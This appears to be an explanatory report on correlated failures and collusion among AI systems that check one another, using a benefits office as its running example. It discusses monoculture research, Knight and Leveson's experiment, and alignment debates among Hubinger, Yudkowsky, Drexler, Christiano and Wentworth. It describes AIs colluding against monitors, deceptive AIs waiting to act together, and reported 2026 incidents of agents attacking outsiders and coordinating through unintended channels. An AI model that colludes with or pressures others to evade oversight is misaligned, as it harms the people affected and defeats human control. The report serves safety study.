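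In a simple example, two neighbouring benefits offices each need one caseworker, and there are three applicants, worth 10, 1 and 0. Errors in ranking them follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order and a higher φ means greater accuracy. The human evaluators have a φ of 3, so the correct ranking is three times as likely as one with a single pair reversed and 27 times as likely as the exact reverse. The algorithm has a φ of 3.5. A human evaluator therefore puts the best applicant first 69% of the time, compared with 73% for the algorithm.

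Working through the six possible rankings gives the average value of each office's hire:

| What the offices use | Average value of the hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 5.13 each |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its evaluator | 5.37 with the algorithm, 4.99 with the evaluator |
| Both use the algorithm | 5.10 each |

Each office does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other office uses its own evaluator, choosing the algorithm yields 5.37 instead of 5.13. If the other office uses the algorithm, choosing it too yields 5.10 instead of 4.99. So both choose the algorithm and get 5.10 each, when they could have had 5.13 with separate evaluators. They do worse because the best applicant is more likely to go unhired. The algorithm ranks her last 6.0% of the time, and then neither office hires her. With separate evaluators, she goes unhired only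 5.0% of the time, because both evaluators have to undervalue her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result for two firms under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, so for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

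The theorem shows that the harm is possible, but the harm may well be small. The two offices lose less than 1%. In a computed example with three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan find an average of about 0.551 per firm with the algorithm and 0.552 without it; in another case the loss is about 4%. A good enough algorithm also removes the problem. If φ were 4 for the algorithm, the offices would get 5.17 each by sharing it. In Plackett-Luce, another common ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and with some kinds of error a firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

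Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) For any number of firms and sources of advice, when every firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best total the firms could have reached by coordinating their choice of advice. In the example, the offices would do best by using different sources, for a total of 10.36. When both choose the algorithm, they get 10.19, a loss of only 1.6%.

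Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer rather reassuring, and for hiring it probably is. It is less reassuring for safety, because the bound requires that no candidate be worth less than zero, and outcomes such as a wrongful eviction have negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow negative values and construct cases in which sharing turns an overall gain into an overall loss. The bound also assumes that the advice is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. Critics of monoculture fear a shared bias most, and if the advice is badly biased the loss has no limit, although Kleinberg and colleagues show that it grows gradually with the size of the bias.

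### People whom every system fails

Hiring firms care about the average quality of the people they hire, but an applicant cares whether any firm hires her. Bommasani and colleagues define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They were thinking of markets such as automated hiring, where one supplier, HireVue, had 700 corporate customers, including more than 30 of the 100 largest American companies.

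*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between shared and separate errors with three companies hiring from the same ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no job. If each rejects a different pair, every candidate still has at least two chances. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so checking the companies one at a time would not reveal the difference.

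Bommasani and colleagues measured homogenization as the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent. They then tested whether sharing components raises this ratio. In one set of experiments, they trained models for related tasks, such as predicting a borrower's credit risk and the size of the loan. Some groups of models learned from the same records and others from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were almost identical, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often.

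Sharing a base model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected systems built on a base model called CLIP to fail more alike than systems trained from scratch, but the systems trained from scratch failed more alike. The researchers suspect that these systems had all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had already been trained on a much larger collection of images. Among the systems built on CLIP, those that left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top failed most alike. The benefits office should therefore ask its suppliers which base model they used and how they adapted it.

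Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a 2020–2022 audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. The systems recognised emotions in faces, spoken commands, and positive or negative opinions in text, with three competing systems for each task. In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The expected rates below are the product of the three systems' failure rates.

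| Task and dataset | Failure rate of each system | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces, FER+ | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands, DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Opinions in text, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands, FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |

As the beta-factor model predicts, the gap is widest for FLUENT, where the individual systems are best. The rate at which all three fail is often about half the best system's failure rate, so neither competitor would have helped with about half of that system's mistakes. The earlier calculation for the benefits office assumed that only a tenth of each check's misses had a shared cause.

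Improving one system did little for the people whom every system had failed. When Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 errors on cases that both competitors also got wrong, but it made 78 new errors of the same kind. Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

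The systems may have failed together because some examples are harder than others, rather than because they shared components. Toups and colleagues found that joint failures on FER+ were more common for faces whose expressions human labellers disagreed about, though they also occurred where nearly all the labellers agreed. They calculated that difficulty could explain the overall pattern if roughly a quarter of the examples were about 3.5 times harder than average. They could not test whether similar data or models caused the joint failures, because the companies disclose so little about their products.

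A tenant whom every system misreads is in the same trouble whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. The office can replace one of two suppliers that share a faulty model, but if the payslips are illegible, it needs better scans. Replacing an AI system with a person does not guarantee a fix either. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than those of two AI models. However, on the darkest skin the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would, while on the lightest skin they did so slightly less often. The dermatologists did not have this problem.

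### Will advanced AI systems be near copies?

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger makes a stronger claim, about shared goals rather than shared mistakes. He expects the advanced AI systems deployed at any one time to be so similar that they will all be aligned, or all misaligned, to about the same degree. Developers may adapt a general system to many tasks, but he thinks this mostly determines which task the system does. He thinks whether it tries to do what people want depends on how developers built the general system, and he expects them to build it in much the same way. He also expects organisations to copy one another's methods even after those methods have shown safety problems.

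This would change the earlier arithmetic for ten agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful. If the ten are perfect copies, the chance that at least one turns harmful falls from about 65% to 10%, but the chance that all of them do rises from one in ten billion to 10%. Society would be less likely to face any harmful AI, but far more likely to have no good AI to restrain the harmful ones.

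Hubinger concludes that developers must get the first advanced system's alignment right when they build it, because later systems will probably inherit it. He also concludes that people may not get a small disaster as a warning. A lone deceptive AI might act too early because a rival AI could act first or its owners could replace it. Deceptive systems with similar goals could instead wait for the best moment and act together, and people might not be able to recover.

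In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that calling AI systems alike makes no sense without saying in what respect. Companies may use the same algorithms but fine-tune on very different data, and the critic thought that alignment depended heavily on the fine-tuning. The critic also asked why misaligned systems should share the same wrong goal. Hubinger answered that training tends to favour goals that are simple proxies for what people wanted, so separate training runs are likely to arrive at similar ones. But similar goals need not produce cooperation. People are structurally very much alike and still fail to coordinate, and two identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself.

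Other readers noted that rival air forces in the Second World War flew very similar monoplanes, which suggests that competitors converge. But the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bomb designs, and both worked. Several training methods might likewise coexist, such as one that produces good chatbots and another that produces agents good at making money. One type of AI could then go wrong early and make people suspicious of the others. The first critic also expected smaller warnings, such as an AI tricking a chief executive out of the company's money long before any AI could threaten humanity.

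Who is right depends largely on whether developers fix an AI's goals when they build the general system or when they adapt it. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments show that adaptation affects which *errors* systems share. This gives the critic a little support, but the models in those experiments did not have goals in Hubinger's sense.

### Similar behaviour from different developers

Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) discusses two cases from 2026 in which AI agents acted against real outsiders during security tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. When the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. In both cases, agents also coordinated through channels not meant for that purpose.

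If the same testing company worked for both developers, it could be a common cause, since one badly isolated test environment might let any model out. Anderson identifies no such company. The institute announced the Mythos incident after its own testing. In the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring and had used models less inclined to refuse such work.

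Anderson looks for a shared cause in training instead. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents in a similar way, though he says this needs confirming. If he is right, two competitors share a weakness because they adopted the same practice, without sharing a model or a supplier. He calls his reading of the OpenAI case somewhat speculative because many details are not yet public.

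He also concludes that copies of one model can fail together without a secret plan. Many agents inside an AI company may work in the same codebase, and if something in it prompts one of them to misbehave, it may prompt them all. An assurance that a model has no lasting bad goals would not rule this out. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a sentence in a claimant's file that leads both the drafting AI and the checking AI to ignore their instructions.

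### Shared parts are often better parts

Defenders of distributed systems can accept much of this and still reply that people share components for good reasons. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that sharing spreads the cost of high-quality data and models over many users, and that one improvement can reach them all. BERT, an early language model that thousands of developers built on, improved performance across a whole field. An office that used an unrelated supplier for every check might make its errors independent but also far more frequent.

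How good this reply is depends on the number of checks. Suppose unrelated checks each miss 10% of errors. Checks built on an excellent shared model each miss only 2%, but half of those misses have a shared cause. The beta-factor formula then gives:

| Number of checks | Errors missed, unrelated checks | Errors missed, checks on a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0001% |

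An office that can afford only one check should buy the better one. With two checks, the choice between better checks that share a component and unrelated checks makes almost no difference. With three, the unrelated checks are ten times better. So the reply justifies sharing a good component, but it does not support the argument that safety comes from many overlapping checks, because the third check adds almost nothing once they share that component.

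Nobody knows which of these columns is closer to the truth for networks of modern AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, while the systems improve quickly. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release may not supply the missing evidence. Gradient Institute says that monoculture collapse among agents was largely a theoretical concern when it described the problem in mid-2025. The support it has cited since comes mainly from benchmarks, on which different language models often make the same mistakes, not from agents working in real organisations.

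Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that even the researchers who audited commercial products did not know what data and models the products used or exactly where customers were using them. Critics can therefore point to deployed systems that fail together and to suppliers that many organisations share, but except in plain outages they can seldom show that sharing a supplier caused the failures.

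## The view that many systems cannot make up for an unsafe design

The calculations so far assume that the checking AI misses errors by accident. It might overlook a wrong refusal because a payslip is hard to read, or because it learned from the same data as the drafting AI. Some writers worry more about AI systems capable enough to miss errors on purpose. They doubt that anyone can make a safe network out of many such systems if nobody knows how to make one of them safe.

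People who hold this view reject the hope that Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls "AI checks and balances". Some AI systems would critique, supervise and even rewrite others, and the right arrangement might be safe even if no single system was.

### Checks that fail by choice

Suppose the drafting AI and the checking AI in the benefits office have each picked up a goal that the city never intended. The drafting AI's goal is to close as many claims as possible, and the checking AI's goal is to get as much computing time as possible. These goals are unrelated, but the two systems could still strike a bargain in which the checker approves hasty refusals and the drafter leaves it most of the office's computing time.

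Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people at almost everything. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he imagines 20 of them, all with different goals, sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the 20 cooperate with one another and leave people out. If one of them designs something and another has to check it, the designer can commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves. This bargain requires trust, which he thinks superintelligences could establish by reasoning about each other's code. People could not join in, because they cannot reason reliably about that code.

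Two AIs with different goals can still gain by working together against people. Suppose each values its own complete control of the world at 1, and both its own shutdown and the other's control at 0. If they report each other and people shut both down, each gets 0. If they overpower people together and toss a coin for control, each gets 0.5 on average. The deal is worthless to them only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each values the other's control at −1 and the average is 0. Unrelated goals therefore leave plenty of room for a deal, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues hoped such goals would keep a population of agents in balance.

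*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds that the AIs may not need to communicate. It argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so superintelligences would arrive at the same ones independently, and each could predict the others by examining its own conclusions. Hubinger's worry about near copies depends on AI systems having similar goals, but this argument requires only similar reasoning.

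The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses this idea in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* It compares the situation to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths fight among themselves, and the children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but this works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

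The supplement also describes a dilemma in using one AI to read another's thoughts. The monitor must be clever enough to understand any trick the other AI might use, but not so clever that people have to worry about the monitor too. The pressure to collude would also be strongest when people most needed honest work, because misaligned AIs helping to build a superintelligence that really is aligned would be about to lose their last chance of power. A companion page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, suggests that rival AIs might avoid destructive conflict by jointly building a successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

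The analogy assumes that every inhabitant is a sociopath. If a few of them cared about the children, even imperfectly, a plotter could not safely approach a stranger, and a coalition that included the children might form first. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody knows how to produce even a few who care.

### Drexler's answer

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks that people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they do not trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates an argument that he says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish around 1990.

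Drexler first questions whether there need to be 20 superintelligent agents at all. He sees intelligence as a resource that people can organise as they organise the staff of a large company. If the benefits office wanted a new rule for irregular wages, several AI systems would compete to draft one and others would look for flaws in the drafts. Managers would consider those flaws when choosing a draft. Specialised agents would then carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget, while separate systems reported on progress. No component would need lasting goals or control of the whole plan.

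He then supposes the components might try to collude anyway, and lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The office examples are this report's own.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Five AIs review a disputed refusal |
| A plot that works without full support | A plot that one defector can spoil | Any reviewer's objection sends the file to a caseworker |
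| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | One AI earns points for finding wrongful refusals, another for finding fraud |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Reviewers see the file but not one another's comments |
| Repeated dealings in the open | Single decisions that others can't observe | Each review starts afresh, with no memory of earlier files |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge | A reviewer does not know which other systems will see the file |

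The bargain between the drafter and the checker illustrates these conditions. The checker must know what the drafter is offering, believe that the drafter will deliver it, and still be around to receive it. If the checker has no memory or private channel and doesn't know who wrote the draft, it has little reason to risk approving the draft. Another reviewer with a different goal may object, leaving the checker with nothing. Drexler adds that good engineering favours most of these conditions anyway. For instance, varied proposals and critics give better answers, and a model that does not change between files gives more consistent ones.

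The pⁿ formula can also work in the overseers' favour. If each of 20 AIs would join a plot with a probability of 90%, and a single refusal exposes it, the chance that all 20 join is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But this assumes that they decide independently. If they reason so similarly that they all decide the same way, the chance is 90%. Drexler's answer therefore depends on diversity that AIs with shared base models and training data may lack.

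Adding systems can also help the plotters. Suppose that any three willing AIs can carry out a plot, and that each AI has a 10% chance of being willing. The chance that at least three are willing is 0.9% among five independent AIs and 32% among 20. Adding systems makes people safer only when one honest system can stop the plot, so the second row of the table matters more than the first.

Yudkowsky replies to Drexler that 20 entities much cleverer than people, all of whom would gain by cooperating, will probably find a way to do so that Drexler did not foresee. Drexler regards this as too general to justify dismissing a whole class of designs. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him. That is a fair logical point, but a city still has to identify an arrangement that works before relying on it. In 2026, as described earlier, OpenAI's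 agents coordinated through channels not meant for coordination, so an office may find it easier to specify narrow channels than to enforce them.

Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep weaker AI systems from cooperating, but asks what those systems could do to stop someone else from building a stronger, dangerous one six months later. Drexler would use them to plan and test defences, and to build them before an attacker had comparable resources. Yudkowsky also dislikes training AI systems to detect one another's deceptions, because that requires them to think about minds and deceit. He would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that ends the project if it starts thinking about minds.

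Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects to the collusion argument on different grounds. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that checks need not depend on what an AI has an incentive to do. Developers can train a critic by rewarding it for compelling objections to other systems' proposals. A critic that held back a good objection would score worse, and training would correct this. He also expects early advanced systems to be too messy for one AI to learn much from another's code, so they would have to judge each other by behaviour, as people do.

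But training can reward only what developers can recognise. If nobody can tell that a critic withheld an objection, its score does not drop. Christiano thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, whereas *AGI Ruin* denies that people could check the plans that matter most. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running. He is optimistic about the period before that, when less powerful systems could help with alignment research.

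### Every extra system is another chance of a bad one

Redundancy gives no protection against a harm that any single part can cause. As in the earlier example of ten agents, each added system raises the chance that at least one is dangerous. If each of 50 independent systems has a probability q of 2% of being dangerous, that chance is 64%, compared with 2% for a single system. If one dangerous system can do irreversible harm, a world with 50 AI projects therefore faces a greater risk of that harm than a world with one.

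Competition may also raise q, the chance that each system is dangerous. If developers hurry because they fear losing to a rival, and q rises from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one dangerous system among 50 rises to 87%. Similarly, a thief with a 50% chance of stealing an AI model from one well-guarded project might do better with three projects to target, even with only a 33% chance at each, because the chance of at least one success is 70%.

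These figures assume that the systems' risks are independent. If the systems were near copies, the chance that at least one is dangerous would stay close to 2%. Critics who use both the 64% figure and Hubinger's prediction of near copies therefore need to say how much of the risk is shared.

The 64% also leaves out the good systems, which might stop a dangerous one. If the other systems stop a dangerous system in time with probability c, the chance that at least one of n systems is dangerous and gets through is 1 − (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ. With q at 2%, 50 systems and c at 90%, that chance is 9.5%, much higher than the 2% risk from a single system with nothing to stop it. To bring the risk from 50 systems down to 2%, c has to reach about 98%. The office might come close to that for a wrongful refusal, where an appeal months later still does some good, but for an engineered pandemic the defenders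 would have to succeed almost every time, and quickly.

One careful developer might also help by finding a reliable method of alignment and sharing it, or by producing evidence of danger that persuades the others to slow down. Extra projects may therefore be worth having while AI systems are too weak to do irreversible harm. Later, when one system could design a weapon that kills most people, a single bad project could undo the work of many good ones.

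### Overseers that bring their own dangers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to using one poorly understood system to restrain another. The title of his essay *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) comes from a comic piece in which the computer scientist James Mickens compares relying on software to correct hardware errors with asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies the comparison to plans in which one AI oversees another, debates it or helps to design it. He argues that a mayor of Tokyo should reject a plan to use Godzilla against Mega-Godzilla, even if its proponents have answered every objection the mayor can think of.

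His reason is that something unforeseen always goes wrong, and these plans offer no way to recover when it does. People ask one AI to oversee another because they can't see the relevant problems themselves. If the overseer misses a problem, nobody is left to notice it. If an AI helps to build its successor and the successor is misaligned, people have no better test to use, since they would already have used it on the first AI.

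Several engineers replied that Mickens was joking and that the claim in his joke is false. Computers routinely correct errors in memory, and data centres keep working when disks fail. Wentworth answered that error correction rests on a mathematical theory, which engineers can use to determine exactly which errors a code will detect and repair. Nobody has such a theory for AI oversight. Another participant in the debate under *Godzilla Strategies* said that reliability engineering deals with mostly random and independent failures, whereas a system that is trying to cause harm is a security problem, because the engineer faces an opponent.

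One of the engineers proposed an overseer whose only power is to switch off the other AI. If this overseer fails, people are no worse off than without it, apart from the cost and the risk that they grow careless because they trust it. This seems right for the benefits office, and it answers the objection that an overseer must be a second danger. It does not show that the overseer will switch off the other AI when it matters. Wentworth expects many such detectors to fail together when the watched system starts to think in a new way. He objects mainly to plans that make AI oversight the primary source of safety. He thinks that if people understood AI systems well enough to trust the overseer, almost all the safety would come from that understanding.

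Others suggested a long chain of overseers, in which a trusted policeman would supervise a slightly stronger one, who would supervise a stronger one still, and so on up to Godzilla. Wentworth thought a hundred levels would just mean a hundred places for something to go wrong. If each link has a 1% chance of failing, a chain of 100 holds only 37% of the time. The defender answered that there could be many interlinked chains, so that a single corrupt policeman would do little harm. Giving every link an independent partner raises the figure to 99%, but if a tenth of each link's failures have a cause that its partner shares, the figure is 90%. Interlinking is therefore a good answer as long as the failures at each level are mostly independent.

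A further objection is that people could back whichever AI treated them better, since weaker parties such as customers and voters often do well when the powerful compete for their favour. Wentworth replied that a contestant as strong as Godzilla would gain less from human help than from not having to watch where it stepped.

### Can the others restrain the strongest?

All of these arguments depend on whether a group of AI systems can overpower one that goes wrong. *"Redundant" AI alignment* gives a simple mathematical model of this. Each of n AIs has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and turns against people with probability p. When one does, the others shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its capability.

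The risk depends on how the AIs' strengths combine. If the others cannot unite, their combined strength is only that of the strongest among them. The most capable AI then always escapes, and the risk of catastrophe is the probability that this AI goes wrong. If p is 5%, the risk is 5% whether there are two AIs or 200. If more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong, adding AIs raises the risk, because the strongest AI in a larger group is usually more capable.

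If the others unite perfectly, their capabilities add up. Suppose three AIs have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them has capability x. The capabilities of the other two are equally likely to fall anywhere in a square with sides of 1, and their sum is less than x in a triangle of area x²/2. That area averages 1/6 over all values of x. Any of the three could be the one that outweighs the other two, so the total probability is 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. The same calculation for n AIs gives 1/(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1.

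| Number of AIs | Chance that the strongest outweighs all the others | Risk of catastrophe with p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1/24 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 1/362,880 | 0.00001% |

This is a much faster improvement than the pⁿ formula gives for large n, but it assumes that the fault strikes one AI at a time. If a tenth of the 5% comes instead from a fault that turns all the AIs at once, there is a 0.5% chance that no AI is left to restrain the others. With five AIs, the total risk is then about 0.7%, more than three times the figure in the table, and adding more AIs cannot bring it below 0.5%. The model also counts every other AI as a helper, even one that has gone wrong and would join the rebel.

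*"Redundant" AI alignment* then assumes that AIs lose some of their combined capability when they work together. It divides the total capability of M cooperating AIs by Mᶜ, where a higher c means a greater loss. With c at 0.5, four equal AIs are only twice as strong as one, and with c at 1 they are no stronger than one. Another factor, a, reflects whether escaping is easier than catching. The essay's middle guess for a is about 0.37, which reduces the pursuers' effective strength to little more than a third of what it would otherwise be, because an AI planning to escape can hide its intentions and choose when to act.

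Capabilities may not be spread evenly. If each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, small differences in luck compound, and a few AIs become far more capable than the rest. In an early scenario, an AI one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median AI. With guesses for p, c and a drawn from broad ranges, the risk is 15% or less with 95% confidence for ten AIs, and about 1% or less for 200. In a later scenario, the same AI is about 24 times as capable as the median, and risks above 10% remain quite likely even with 200 AIs. The essay recommends redundancy for the early stages of superhuman AI but predicts that it will become less effective, perhaps quickly.

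This model cannot settle the dispute with Yudkowsky because it assumes that someone has already learned to align an AI with a given person's wishes. It also counts a catastrophe only when the rebel escapes capture, but in the argument from repeated chances, a weak AI can do irreversible harm before the others catch it, no matter how many others there are.

### Motives and second chances

Much of the disagreement is about how far AI motives will vary. Drexler's argument depends on some systems gaining by exposing others, or at least having no interest in the plot. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary variety is not enough, because AIs that want different things can still divide the proceeds. Goals that overlap a little with human ones would support Drexler's argument more than goals that merely differ from one another. For example, a system that wanted tenants to keep their homes would lose something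 by joining the plot, whatever its share of the proceeds.

The other main disagreement is over whether people can recover from a failure. Christiano accepts that one critical attempt may have to succeed the first time, but he expects to learn a great deal from experiments and smaller failures before it. *If Anyone Builds It* treats that learning as largely unavailable, and asks what people would do if they caught an AI cheating. The benefits office can switch back to last month's model and reopen the files. But if all of a developer's models cheat and its rivals are a few months behind, the developer may have no earlier version worth going back to.

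## How far AI systems make the same mistakes

Even if the two AI systems in the benefits office have no hidden goals and don't collude, they can miss the same error, so the city needs to know how often the checking AI catches the drafting AI's mistakes. Buying the two systems from different companies seems sensible, since separate teams should make different mistakes. Software engineers tested that idea on human programmers in the 1980s, and researchers have recently tested it on several hundred language models.

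### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Makers of critical software sometimes use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The computers run all the versions and use the majority result. The method is appealing because if n versions each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent, the chance that they all fail together is pⁿ. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Another pair controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

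Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to read radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification, which the researchers had already cleared of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests.

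Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two other students tested for only one of these angles. None of these shared faults came from copying or from a bad specification. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both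 universities, and the student with the most experience of such systems shared several faults with the others.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce correlated failures. A city that buys from two suppliers should therefore not expect different offices and programming tools alone to make the suppliers' failures much more independent.

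### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately built systems tend to fail on the same cases if some cases are harder than others.

Suppose the office picks two checking systems, independently and at random, from all those that competent suppliers might have built. For each claim, let q be the fraction of those possible systems that would get it wrong. This fraction is low for a claim with clear payslips and high for one with a smudged scan. The chance that both chosen systems get a given claim wrong is q × q. Over the whole mixture of claims, that chance is the average of q², written E[q²].

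The variance of q measures how much difficulty varies between claims, and by definition

Var(q) = E[q²] − E[q]²

Rearranging gives

chance that both fail = E[q]² + Var(q)

The first term is what independence predicts, since E[q] is the failure rate of a single system. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if every claim is equally hard, which is very unlikely in practice.

Suppose that 90% of claims are easy and 10% are hard, and that each AI system gets 1% of the easy claims and half of the hard ones wrong. Each system's average error rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%. If errors were independent across all claims, two systems would both be wrong on 0.059², or 0.35%, of them. If errors are independent only among claims of the same difficulty, both systems are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of claims, about seven times as many. When the first system is wrong,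 the second is also wrong 43% of the time, because the claim is likely to be a hard one.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, with hard and easy claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.25% |

These systems share no model, data or supplier, so replacing one supplier with another would not change the figures. In one respect they compare well with the beta-factor model, where a shared cause sets a floor on the failure rate, because each further check still catches half of the remaining errors on hard claims. The error rate has a floor only if there are claims that every system anyone could have built would get wrong.

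Voting does much worse. A majority of three systems is wrong on hard claims half the time, just as a single system is. Across all claims, the majority is wrong 5.0% of the time, which is hardly better than the 5.9% of a single system. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong only 1.0% of the time. When most systems get a claim wrong, adding votes raises the error rate. On claims that 60% of systems get wrong, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote among five 68%.

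Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which a single program failed once in 5,000 runs. A vote among five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions had failed independently. Reaching one failure in a billion runs took 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. They had to make up the figures for how much difficulty varied between inputs, because nobody had measured it.

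The proof assumes that both systems come from the same population, so that the same claims are hard for both. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. If the two methods have difficulties q₁ and q₂, the covariance of q₁ and q₂ replaces the variance, and it can be negative. For example, one system might read scanned payslips while another consults tax records. If claims with illegible scans mostly had good tax records, and claims with poor tax records mostly had legible scans, the pair would do better than two independent checks. The paper describes this as a theoretical possibility.

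### What ten correlated checks are worth

Suppose that ten AI systems each estimate a household's income and the office takes the average. Each estimate has an error with variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For n systems there are n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by n² to get from the sum to the average gives

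variance of the average = v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For m independent systems the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of checks:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten checks with a correlation r of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent checks, and a hundred are equivalent to about 1.66. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, so the office would gain more from lowering r than from buying any number of additional systems.

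The formula applies to averages. For checks that either catch an error or miss it, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a model of shared failure much like the beta-factor model. All the agents share one outcome with probability r, and otherwise they are independent. If ten agents each miss 10% of errors and r is 0.6, about 6% of errors get past all ten, so together they catch about as many errors as 1.2 independent agents would.

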